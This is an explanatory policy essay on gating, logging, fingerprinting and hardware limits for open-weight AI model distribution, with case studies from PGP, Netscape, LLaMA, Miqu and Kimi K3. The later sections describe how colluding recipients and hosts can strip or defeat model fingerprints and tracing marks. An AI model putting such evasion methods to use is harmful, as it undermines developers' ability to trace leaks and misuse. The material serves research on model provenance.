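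The developer can also add questions to the form. The example in the documentation has fields for company and country, and a checkbox for promising non-commercial use. Nobody checks the answers unless the developer does.

For each request, the developer can see the user's username, profile name and email address, the time, and whether the request succeeded. Access goes to individuals, never to whole organisations, so each colleague is supposed to make a separate request, but one of them could download the file and put it on a shared disk.

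This list shows who asked for the model, not necessarily who downloaded it. Users must be logged in to download a gated model, so Hugging Face's servers can connect each download to an account. But the detailed logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers replace the account with an irreversible code, so a developer may have no direct way to match the names to the downloads.

Developers can withdraw a user's access at any time, which stops further downloads but doesn't remove copies the user already has. They can also block users in the European Union, for example because the model's licence excludes them. Hugging Face works out where users are from their network addresses, so someone in Paris who connects through a server in New York would appear to be in the United States.

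A developer who wants a stricter check can run it on another site and have a script admit the people who pass. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2, requiring applicants to request access on its own website. Developers can charge for access the same way, by admitting people only after they have paid on another site. A developer can therefore identify and charge the people it admits, but not those who get the model from them.

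Manual approval can be quick. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* told users to expect an answer about Llama 2 within one working day. But rejected applicants may have little idea why they were turned away. In 2026 Meta rejected several requests for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. One applicant, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, was an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. Another, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and described a robotics project. Both offered more information. Meta may have had good reasons to refuse, but a short form gives honest applicants few ways to prove their claims.

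### American checks on encryption downloads

The United States ran a much larger trial of download checks in the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. A company could sell the software in an American shop, but posting it on the internet might count as an illegal export.

One of the first programs affected was PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which encrypts email. MIT announced version 2.6 on 26 May 1994 and offered it only to users in the United States. Abelson, Schiller and colleagues explained in *Questions and Answers about MIT's Release of PGP 2.6* (1994) that even Canadians would have to wait while MIT took legal advice. MIT made the program available to Canadians in July 1995, after consulting the State Department. According to MIT (1995), they had to state that they were Canadian citizens and that the program would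 either be used in Canada by Canadians or be returned to the United States.

Jeffrey Schiller, who ran the download site in his spare time, described its checks in *Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (1996). Users first answered questions about export law and the licence. The server then looked up the name of the user's computer and accepted names ending in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. Anyone whose computer name ended in .net or .org needed a personal exception.

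About 20 people a day wrote to ask for an exception, or more than 7,000 a year at that rate. Schiller had to keep the list of exceptions in two places and two formats. Some computers had no name that the server could look up. Their owners could get a copy only by email, and Schiller was too busy to send them. The check was turning away Americans, while a foreign company with a .com address could pass it.

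Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had more to lose than a volunteer at a university. It had a version with 128-bit encryption for the American market and a weaker one for export. (Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try.) In November 1995, Netscape engineer Jeff Weinstein wrote in *Spam the Sign!* that the company's lawyers thought executives could go to jail for putting the strong version on a download site, even one with export checks.

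Other American sites were already offering encryption software with very light checks. In a text file on its site, the encryption company RSA Data Security gave citizens the name of a hidden directory that contained the software. The name included a random number. Netscape wanted official approval. Tom Weinstein of Netscape (1996), another participant in the discussions, wrote that MIT reportedly had a letter approving its system, but that the State Department would not give Netscape one because it was reconsidering its guidelines. After months of negotiation, Netscape got temporary permission in 1996. Tech Monitor reported that officials worried foreigners, possibly including terrorist groups, would download the browser.

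In return, Netscape had to ask for each user's name, address, email address and telephone number, and keep the answers in case law enforcement needed them. The notice on the form, quoted in Jeff Weinstein's *Netscape download requirements* (1996), warned users that Netscape logged all submissions and that false statements could break export law. Users who objected could take the weaker version or buy the strong one in a shop.

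The site compared the answers with databases of addresses. When Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, accidentally typed the area code for New York City, the site reported an error. But Adam Shostack, another user, gave an address that was ten years out of date and got the browser. He was entitled to it, and saw no reason to hand over an unlisted phone number. The check apparently tested whether an address and an area code matched, but not whether they belonged to the person typing. A foreigner with an American telephone directory could probably have passed.

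### How soon copies appeared abroad

PGP 2.6 was on Italian sites within a week of MIT's announcement. rishab (1994), in *PGP 2.3 vs 2.6 outside the US*, pointed out that this proved somebody had exported it illegally. Finding the previous few versions abroad did not prove illegal export, because programmers outside the United States had developed them and Americans had imported them.

People abroad did not strictly need MIT's copy either. Abelson and colleagues noted that MIT had published the new message format, so foreign programmers could adapt the older version to work with 2.6 without anyone exporting a program.

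Netscape's browser spread abroad just as easily. When Junger described his mistake with the area code in July 1996, Lucky Green (1996) replied that the American version was already on the usual foreign sites and suggested that he download it from one of them next time. By then, even an American who was allowed to have the browser could get a foreign copy with less trouble than the official one.

The log also missed copies that people obtained lawfully within the United States. On 20 July, Floyd (1996) announced that the strong version was available from a shared directory at MIT, where many people could run it after a single download. By October, a $49 book about Netscape included it on a CD, and anyone who bought the book with cash would have left no record. Robichaux (1996), in *Netscape does the right thing*, noticed a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" label on the book's back cover.

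Some sites made the request but expected it to have little effect. One archive's notice, *NOT FOR EXPORT*, asked foreigners to look elsewhere and added that this did not affect distribution, apart from a small inconvenience. A server in Finland carried a copy of the notice. A similar form, *Encryption Software Access*, asked whether the user was in the United States or Canada "right now", and it ended up on a server in the Netherlands.

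### What the encryption rules still achieved

The government kept its export controls even though it knew that strong encryption was available abroad. In December 1996 it moved most of these controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), quoted President Clinton's finding that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available from other countries.

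Under this rule, putting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the site took adequate precautions. The site had to check that the user's computer was in the United States, warn the user about export controls, and get the user to acknowledge them. It did not have to ask for the user's name. Alternatively, the site could get the bureau's written approval for other precautions. Printed source code remained exempt, so a programmer could mail a book of code to Germany but not a floppy disk containing the same text.

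Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, wrote that under these controls American companies could offer browsers for unrestricted download at the end of 1999 only with 56-bit encryption, up from 40 bits a few years earlier. He concluded that there was in effect no legal way to export encryption source code electronically, except to Canada, so American programmers could not easily work on free encryption software with people in other countries.

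Most foreign users also got weaker software. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported that customers outside North America had been limited to low- and medium-grade encryption until the government relaxed its rules. Netscape then offered the 128-bit version worldwide. Foreign users could have found a strong copy years earlier if they had looked, but most presumably used the version Netscape offered them.

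So the rules were fairly good at controlling what respectable companies published and what ordinary users had by default, but they did little to stop anyone who wanted a particular file. If the government hoped to keep most foreign communications easy to read, the rules partly succeeded. Checks on AI models, however, usually aim to stop a small number of people from doing something dangerous, and those people are more likely than the average browser user to look for another copy.

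### LLaMA and its successors

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of large language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, the weights were circulating publicly, and anyone could get them without applying.

Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies. Such a request can remove a file from a site that complies, but it does not stop peer-to-peer sharing. Meta no longer knew who had the model, although it still had an accurate list of the people it had approved.

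Ungated copies of later Llama models appeared without a leak. Meta kept a gate on its own Hugging Face pages, but its licence lets people who have the weights redistribute them on certain conditions, such as including a copy of the licence, and other accounts have uploaded them without a gate. In the thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and had also failed to get approval through Meta's website. Another user suggested looking for ungated versions, such as Unsloth's.

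In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta had given someone the model on Llama.com but refused it on the other site. The reply said that approval was manual and the result "happened to be different", and again mentioned that other copies were available. A person whom Meta rejects can therefore often get a copy of the same model on the same host in a few clicks.

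Download counts do not show how many people have avoided Meta's gate in this way. Accounts that convert other developers' models receive a large share of Hugging Face's downloads, but many of the original models never had a gate.

If a developer allows redistribution, a gate cannot keep any particular person from getting the model. It still gives the developer a record of people who accepted the licence and a way to contact them.

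### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose a developer does forbid redistribution and gives a model to n people, each of whom leaks it with probability p. A given recipient keeps the model private with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all n keep it private with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that each recipient leaks (p) | 20 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 5,000 recipients |
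|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. To give the model to 1,000 people and keep the risk of a leak below 5%, a developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking it to be below about 1 in 20,000, and no application form can measure trustworthiness that precisely.

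Better vetting also helps little when the group is large. With 5,000 recipients, halving p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 lowers the chance of a leak only from 99% to 92%. Keeping p at 1 in 1,000 but cutting the group to 20 recipients lowers it to 2%.

The formula is simplistic in several ways. Recipients are not independent if they keep the model on the same server, since one break-in would affect all of them. Recipients also differ in p, and a single careless one can account for most of the risk. The risk also grows over time. If p is each recipient's chance of leaking the model in a given year, then 20 recipients with a p of 1 in 1,000 have about a 10% chance of at least one leak over five years.

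None of this applies if the licence lets recipients pass the model on. The publisher then has no leak to prevent, and somebody will eventually upload a copy.

### What an incomplete log can do

After the first leak, the log still identifies the people who came through the gate, and it may still cover most users. But the people who most want to hide are the least likely to be in it. Suppose 10,000 people download a model through a gate and 5,000 get it elsewhere, and that 100 of the 15,000 intend to do something harmful:

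| | In the log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| All holders | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Holders who intend harm | 10 | 90 |

The log covers two-thirds of the people who have the model, but only a tenth of the harmful users an investigator would want to find. It lists 999 harmless users for each harmful one. If the publisher asked for passports, the names would be more reliable, but some of the ten harmful users in the log would probably get the model elsewhere too.

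The log is more useful to an investigator who already has a suspect. An entry under the suspect's name is evidence that they had the model, and it shows when they asked for it. The investigator learns almost nothing if the name is missing. After a leak from a group of 20, the log also provides a short list of people to question, but a list of 5,000 would help little unless each copy carried its own mark.

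Netscape's log was meant for investigations of this kind. Jeff Weinstein wrote that the company would release information under a court order, but would fight a demand for the entire list as too broad. The police can thus use such a log to investigate one suspect without getting everyone's details.

A log may also deter people who believe it can identify them. Netscape's form warned users that giving a false name could be a crime. But Netscape, whose executives and address everyone knew, probably feared the legal risk more than an anonymous user in another country did. The company held back its strong browser for months, and copies then spread abroad without much difficulty.

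How long a gate delays a leak depends mostly on how many people receive the file and how many want it. PGP 2.6 and LLaMA both leaked in about a week, but many people wanted them. A specialised model held by a few laboratories could plausibly stay private for much longer.

Missing names matter least when the download log is used to send warnings. A developer who discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice can email everyone who requested it. Hospitals and companies have good reason to give a working address, because they want to hear about such problems. Many people who got the model from a colleague may be missing from the log, so the developer should also announce the problem publicly. Even so, emailing a partial list reaches some people who would not have seen the announcement.

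### Biological models

Checks are easiest to justify for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests requiring developers to assess each model's risks, restricting the most dangerous models to vetted researchers, and leaving lower-risk models available to everyone. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose a tiered system in which developers withhold or restrict a model when there is a credible threat of misuse.

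A model of this kind suits managed access, in which people get a model only after someone has vetted them and their purpose. Few people have a legitimate need for the full weights, so n can be small, and most of them work at universities or companies that can confirm their identity and take responsibility for their work. A single misuse could kill a great many people, so even a delay of a year or two, which governments could use to prepare defences, might be worth a lot of inconvenience.

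However, the number of recipients is easy to underestimate. If 20 laboratories receive the weights and ten people in each can copy them, n is 200. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak is then 18%, compared with 2% when n counts only the laboratories. Managed access would therefore need rules about who inside each laboratory can reach the file, as well as a check on the laboratory.

Its value also depends on what else is available. Just Security notes that releasing a model adds little risk if comparable open models already exist, or if the people in question can use advanced closed ones. Checking who downloads one virus model would achieve little if another developer had published an equally capable model without checks. This reasoning is the opposite of the American position on encryption in 1996, and it seems the better rule for a weapon, since an attacker needs only one working copy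 from anywhere.

Developers could let researchers use the model on a controlled server instead of giving them the weights, so the researchers would hold no copies. But Just Security argues that vetted researchers need all of a model's components, and some experiments do require changing the weights or inspecting them directly.

### Activists and anonymous researchers

The strongest objection to identity checks is that some people have good reasons to hide. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that activists need models they can run on their own computers. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she used a closed service, the company could read her requests and a government might later obtain them, whereas a downloaded model would keep them on her machine.

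Gladstein says activists have used AI tools to build online museums about political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents. He concedes that running models locally is still at an early stage, because models that fit on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists want. He also objects that closed services usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. An identity check that accepted only certain countries' documents would exclude people in a similar way.

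Gladstein's main concern is the privacy of requests, which an identity check at download would not affect. A dissident could log in, download the model, disconnect from the internet and use it in private. But the log would show that she had it. Where the police regard an uncensored model as evidence of subversion, that record alone might endanger her, so a compulsory identity check would fail Debian's Dissident test.

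The danger of a log depends partly on who holds it. Netscape could promise to contest a broad demand in an American court, but a host in an authoritarian state might not have that option. Hackers can steal the records, and a company can be sold with its records included. Gladstein mentions that the chipmaker Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so Nvidia may now control the details people gave to Hugging Face.

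A host can reduce the danger by deleting records early or replacing names with irreversible codes, but it can then no longer warn those users or help an investigator find them. It could instead keep email addresses without names. That would be enough for warnings and would let a careful user sign up under a pseudonym, but the police could learn less from the log.

Researchers may also want to avoid asking a developer for permission. Someone who plans to show that a model is unsafe or biased would have to apply to the company that the results might embarrass. On Hugging Face, the developer can block that person without notice, and a rejected applicant cannot apply again. Independent review of these decisions would help, but it would add to the cost of a system that already leaves some applicants waiting.

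These drawbacks are hard to justify for a general-purpose model that people can get from an ungated account anyway. Dissidents and independent researchers would have to identify themselves or break the rules, while criminals would use the ungated copy. Checks are easier to justify for a virus model with 20 recipients, because hardly any activists need one and there may be no other copy.

### Few proposals for compulsory checks

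Few people have proposed making identity checks compulsory for all open-weight downloads. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion put export controls on the weights of closed models and explicitly exempted open ones. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned exporting AI models, including open ones, to China or importing them from China.

One reason Just Security gives for rejecting export controls on open models is that they would force developers to introduce know-your-customer checks. It argues that these checks would destroy the openness that makes the models useful, and that people could get round them through theft or intermediaries. Most other proposals for such checks apply to companies that rent out computing power, so they would identify the people who run a model, not those who download it.

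A developer trying to comply with a ban on exports to China might instead block Chinese network addresses, much as Hugging Face lets developers block European ones. This would spare most users an identity check. But a Chinese company with an office in Singapore could download the model there, and the log would record a visitor from Singapore.

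## Marking each copy so that a leak can be traced

If a publisher gives every recipient a slightly different copy, a leaked copy may show whose it was. The hidden mark, or fingerprint, can be in the model's weights or in its behaviour. Some fingerprints identify the model but not the recipient. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which applies traceable copies to monitoring satellite-navigation interference, distinguishes proving ownership from identifying a recipient, because the second needs a separate identifier in each copy.

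### From the mark to a name

Suppose a developer wants to give a model to 20 laboratories. It can mark each copy differently by changing some of the weights very slightly, in a pattern that only it knows. Or it can train each copy a little further, so that a secret prompt, such as a meaningless string of characters, produces a secret answer, such as "laboratory 7". The developer records which laboratory received which mark. If a copy appears on the internet, the developer looks for the pattern or tries the secret prompts, and then checks the record.

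Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, note that a provider may need hundreds or thousands of marks for one model, and that earlier methods required a separate training run for each. They trained a second network, a generator, that takes a description of the secret prompt and answer and produces a small set of weight changes in one pass. The provider then adds these changes to the model. Chen and colleagues tested 300 descriptions on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and report high accuracy with little harm to the models' other abilities. Much larger models may be harder to mark this way.

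A mark identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who leaked it. If an intruder steals laboratory 7's copy, the mark will still point to laboratory 7. The developer also knows all the marks and could produce a second copy with laboratory 7's mark. A laboratory that denies the leak may therefore reasonably ask for an outsider to keep the record.

### Why a public file cannot carry everyone's mark

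In an open-weight release, everyone downloads the same file. OpenAI could put a mark in gpt-oss-120b to identify the model, but the millions of copies people download each month would all carry the same mark. Content delivery networks and BitTorrent also rely on everyone receiving identical files.

A host could make a marked copy for each logged-in user, perhaps with a generator like Chen and colleagues'. But suppose Alice puts her copy on a mirror, where 10,000 people download it. All 10,001 copies have Alice's mark. If one of those people uses the model for fraud, the mark will lead the investigator to Alice, who has done nothing wrong if the licence allows redistribution. Individual marks are therefore much more useful for a restricted release, where passing on the file is itself the breach.

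### What the detector needs to see

An investigator who has a suspect model's weights can examine them directly. Often, though, the model runs behind a website, and the investigator can only send prompts and read the answers. *iSeal* (2025) calls access to a suspect model's weights impractical in litigation, because somebody could falsely claim ownership of another developer's model in order to steal it. Methods such as *EverTracer* (2025) need an intermediate level of access, in which the investigator can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

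Detectors do not always need an inserted mark, because training leaves a model with its own peculiarities. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, used these to test whether one model derives from another. They sent ordinary prompts to the suspect model, then calculated how likely the original model and three unrelated models would have been to choose each successive word of its answers. If the original is much more likely than the others to choose those words, the suspect probably derives from it.

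The suspects included versions that had gone through fine-tuning (further training), merging with another model, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. The table shows the share of derived versions that the method found when it wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, next to the results for HuRef, an older method that needs the weights:

| Original model | Yang and colleagues, prompts only | HuRef, with the weights |
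|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% | 89.3% |

So prompts alone can work about as well as the weights, though they did not for Llama-3.1-8B. A 3% error rate is high for searching a whole site. If 100 of 10,000 models derive from the original, a test that finds 90% of them will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 297 of the other 9,900, so a match is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence by itself.

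Tests of origin have already had some effect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 model whose developers had not credited the model they built it from. Outsiders compared the two models' behavior, and the developers eventually withdrew Llama3-V. Cisco has since published a free tool for companies that have lost track of which models they are running. The tool compares two models' weights, their structure and the way they split text into tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

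These natural peculiarities cannot identify a recipient, since every copy inherits them. They also make poor proof of ownership, because anyone who can query a model can work them out and claim the model as their own. With an inserted mark, only the developer should know the secret beforehand.

### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ, and may be able to produce a third version that matches neither. Suppose each mark consists of four positions, and each position is 0 or 1:

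| Recipient | Mark |
|---|---|
| Alice | 0 1 1 0 |
| Bob | 0 0 1 1 |

Alice and Bob see that their copies differ in the second and fourth positions, so they can choose either value for each. They cannot see that the first and third positions belong to the mark, because their copies agree there. If they publish a copy marked 0111 and that happens to be Carol's mark, the developer will accuse Carol.

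In the late 1990s Boneh and Shaw designed the first reasonably practical codes to prevent this. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the length of their code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos later reduced this to the square, and proved that no code can do better. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the length of Tardos's code as:

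ℓ = 100 c² ln(n/ε)

Here ℓ is the number of positions in the mark, n is the number of recipients, c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent person. The developer fills in the positions at random, making 1 common in some positions and rare in others. When a copy leaks, the developer scores each recipient by how well their mark matches the one in the leaked copy, and a match on a rare value counts for more. Matches and mismatches tend to cancel out for an innocent person, but not for the colluders taken together. The code aims to catch at least one colluder.

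With 1,000 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation, n/ε is a million, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. For two colluders, the code needs 100 × 4 × 13.8, or about 5,500 positions. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, later calculated that a code about five times shorter can achieve typical error rates:

| Colluders (c) | Tardos's formula | Five times shorter |
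|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,526 | 1,105 |
| 5 | 34,539 | 6,908 |
| 10 | 138,155 | 27,631 |

Doubling the number of colluders the code must resist makes it four times as long. Increasing the number of recipients from 1,000 to a million makes it only 1.5 times as long, so a large group of colluders is a much bigger problem for a developer than a large number of recipients.

Model weights do not fit this theory neatly, because colluders can blend two numbers instead of choosing one, and the detector may misread the mark that remains. *ZK-Trace* notes that DeepMarks, an earlier system that put such codes into models, assumed the detector could read the mark exactly.

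*BlackCATT* (2026) tests collusion in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and each receives copies along the way. Ordinary secret-prompt marks were not enough to trace a combined copy. Marks trained against simulated groups of colluders did better, and mostly still worked when the participants combined their copies by a method not used in training. However, real colluders could also try to remove the marks after combining the copies.

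### How well marks survive changes

Most people who modify open models are not trying to hide anything, and light modification leaves plenty of evidence of a model's origin. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares the weights of Llama-2-7B with those of six models that other developers built from it. On one measure, similarity stayed above 0.99 after further training on up to 1.8 billion tokens, but fell to 0.94 after 13 billion and to about 0.5 after 500 billion or more. A company can afford to train on that much text, though few individuals can.

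Whether inserted marks survive further training is less predictable. One of the better-known schemes, Instructional Fingerprinting, uses prompts containing rare tokens. In *DNF* (2026), all of Instructional Fingerprinting's marks survived two further rounds of training on 5,000 examples each, while those of another scheme, HashChain, disappeared. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), further training on French conversations erased Instructional Fingerprinting's marks from two small models and left only 40% working in a model with 8 billion parameters. *KinGuard* (2026) also reports unreliable results for a version of Instructional Fingerprinting. A developer who reads that a scheme survives fine-tuning would need to know which model was tested, what data it was fine-tuned on, and how much training it received.

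Merging gives similarly mixed results. HashChain's marks had largely vanished when the marked model made up half of the mixture. The marks in *ForgetMark* (2026) survived a wide range of mixtures but faded with further training. *KinGuard*'s own marks stayed near 100% under four methods of merging. Researchers usually choose the conditions for testing a new scheme against older ones, so some of these successes will probably look weaker when other people repeat the tests.

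All of the schemes do much worse against someone who wants to avoid detection. Nasery and colleagues tested ten of them against a host that knew how the scheme worked but not the secret prompts. The host defeated every check for eight schemes, 94% of checks for the ninth and 65% for the tenth, while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers. The tests covered only detection by prompts, so someone with access to the weights might still have found the mark.

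Marks are therefore likely to catch people who don't know about them or don't bother to hide. Many leakers may be like this, but someone planning a serious crime has a strong reason to be more careful.

### OML and payment for use

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable, and loyal", proposes using marks to collect payment for models that anyone can download. Ideally, the model would work properly only on requests the owner had authorised, but Cheng and colleagues prove that no such system can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised requests. The version they built, OML 1.0, instead detects unauthorised use after it happens.

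The developer first trains the model to give secret answers to a set of secret prompts. Companies that want to offer the model to the public sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use to a central platform. Testers then pose as customers and send the secret prompts to these companies' services. If a service gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of that request, the company loses its deposit.

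If a company fails to report a fraction α of its requests, the chance that n tests catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − α)^n

If a company hides 10% of its requests, 44 tests give a 99% chance of catching it. If it hides 1%, the same chance requires 459 tests. If half the marks have stopped working, each test is half as likely to succeed, so a 99% chance of catching the company that hides 10% requires 90 tests.

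Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 secret prompts into a model with 7 billion parameters while keeping its accuracy close to the original. When they inserted up to 2,000, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If each prompt carried one position of a tracing code, 1,000 prompts would be slightly too few to trace two colluders among 1,000 recipients, even with the shorter code in the table. More efficient codes exist, and a prompt with many possible answers could carry more information, but a developer would still have little spare capacity.

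Like the H.264 streaming fees, OML avoids counting copies because the company pays for the use it reports. But the deposit gives the platform no leverage over a company that never signed the licence. The formula also assumes that a company cannot tell testers from customers or suppress the secret answers. Nasery and colleagues' later study, which several OML researchers also worked on, makes that assumption hard to rely on. Proving a violation in public also reveals the secret prompt, which other companies can then block.

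### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. It performed surprisingly well. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes how people began to suspect a connection with the French company Mistral. The model's Hugging Face page said it used Mistral's prompt format, and "miqu" looked like an abbreviation of "Mistral quantized".

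Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

The case is not good evidence that tracing works, though the watermark may have helped Mistral privately. Mensch did not say that the watermark exposed the customer. He also did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, or whether Mistral had managed to read the mark in the leaked files. The public had connected the model to Mistral without the watermark. Mistral had only a few customers, so it might have found the source by asking them. Even a different mark for each customer would normally have identified only the customer, not the employee.

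The mark did not lead to the leaked model's removal. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". A year later, miqudev's page for *miqu-1-70b* included his suggested edit and still listed all three model files. By then, other people had built on them. For example, Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* offers a larger model assembled from overlapping sections of the leaked one.

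### Copies that nobody tests

Suppose a developer finds laboratory 7's mark in a model on a public website. The mark would be the same no matter how many other people had leaked copies. The developer could search peer-to-peer networks for more, but would again miss copies kept offline.

The developer also cannot send a secret prompt to a model on a computer that never connects to the internet. But if the police seize that computer, they can examine the weights directly. A surviving mark could show that the file came from laboratory 7, even if the computer's owner never appeared in a download log.

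## Controlling who runs a model instead of who holds a copy

People who downloaded PGP in 1994 could run it on the same computer, so a government that failed to stop the download could do little to stop them using it. The largest AI models are also easy to copy, but running them takes hardware that few people own. Governments and developers can therefore try to check users through the companies that own the hardware, even if they cannot tell who has the weights.

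### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the size of the file is:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A byte has 8 bits, so over a connection of 100 megabits a second the download takes:

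(1.4 trillion × 8) / 100 million = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

That is a long wait, but no one has to watch the computer. Running the model is much harder. To produce text at a useful speed, a computer needs to keep the weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, holding the weights alone takes at least 18 accelerators (1,400 / 80 = 17.5).

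The published file is somewhat bigger than this. Willison's (2026) blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3*, explains that Moonshot stored most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 but kept the rest at 16 bits. MXFP4 takes slightly more than 4 bits per number because each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. At this size, the file takes about 35 hours to download and at least 20 accelerators to hold.

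The accelerators also need memory for the conversation. AMD estimates that K3's weights and one conversation of a million tokens would together fill 71% of the memory on eight of its MI355X accelerators, before counting the software's working space. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the practical minimum is eight MI355Xs, eight of Nvidia's B300s or 16 of its B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, because large, closely connected groups run the model more efficiently.

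K3 does less arithmetic than its size suggests. According to Moonshot AI's description page, K3 has 896 sets of weights called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4% of the total. But the choice of experts changes from one token to the next, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. For someone who wants to run K3 at home, memory is therefore a bigger constraint than computing power.

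By the same arithmetic, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes. It downloads in a little over five minutes and runs on a laptop.

A student with a large disk could download K3 without being able to run it properly, and the host's log would record the same single download as it would for someone with a data centre. For the largest models, a list of people with enough hardware would therefore be much shorter than a list of people who hold the weights, many of whom cannot use them.

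### Renting the hardware

Few people need to buy the machines. Hyperstack, which rents them out, reports running K3 for $64 an hour at its "spot" price, the rate for spare capacity. A full day at that price costs $1,536, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a small company or a criminal group.

People can also pay a company to run the model for them. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens a user sends and $15 per million the model writes, so a 2,000-token answer would cost three cents.

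The hardware requirement therefore keeps few people from using K3, but it makes most users go through a company, which usually has their payment details and can close their account. Someone who runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop doesn't have to deal with anyone after the download.

Moonshot's licence requires a business that sells access to K3 as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially, if the business and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot can ask these companies for money without knowing how many copies of K3 exist, much as patent holders charge manufacturers for devices. The companies are easy to find because they advertise, and they know their revenue from their accounts. But like any licence condition, this one works only if Moonshot can enforce it where the companies operate.

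### Smaller versions of the same model

Within two days of K3's release, Unsloth had compressed it to run on less hardware by storing the weights less precisely. The smallest version takes up 594 gigabytes. Given the same text, its most likely next token matches the full model's 79% of the time. An 861-gigabyte version matches 90% of the time.

The damage is hard to judge from those percentages. The compressed model can produce a different word and still give a good answer, but over a long task the differences can add up. Unsloth calls the smallest version "surprisingly usable". It also reports that some other people's compressed versions are larger and much worse, so file size alone does not show how well a copy works.

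Unsloth recommends that a computer's ordinary memory and accelerator memory together be about as large as the model file. A computer with less can read the weights from disk as it needs them, but it runs the model much more slowly.

A user called hellohazime shrank Unsloth's smallest version further by deleting 256 of its 896 experts, choosing those that mattered least for English and programming. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF* reports that the remaining 441 gigabytes fit on one Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model solved five of eight programming tasks, but eight is too few to show how good it is in general. hellohazime expects it to be bad at Chinese, Japanese and other languages.

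| Model | File size | Download at 100 megabits a second | 80-gigabyte accelerators for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 1, or a laptop |
| K3 with experts removed (hellohazime) | 441 GB | 10 hours | 6 |
| K3, smallest compressed version (Unsloth) | 594 GB | 13 hours | 8 |
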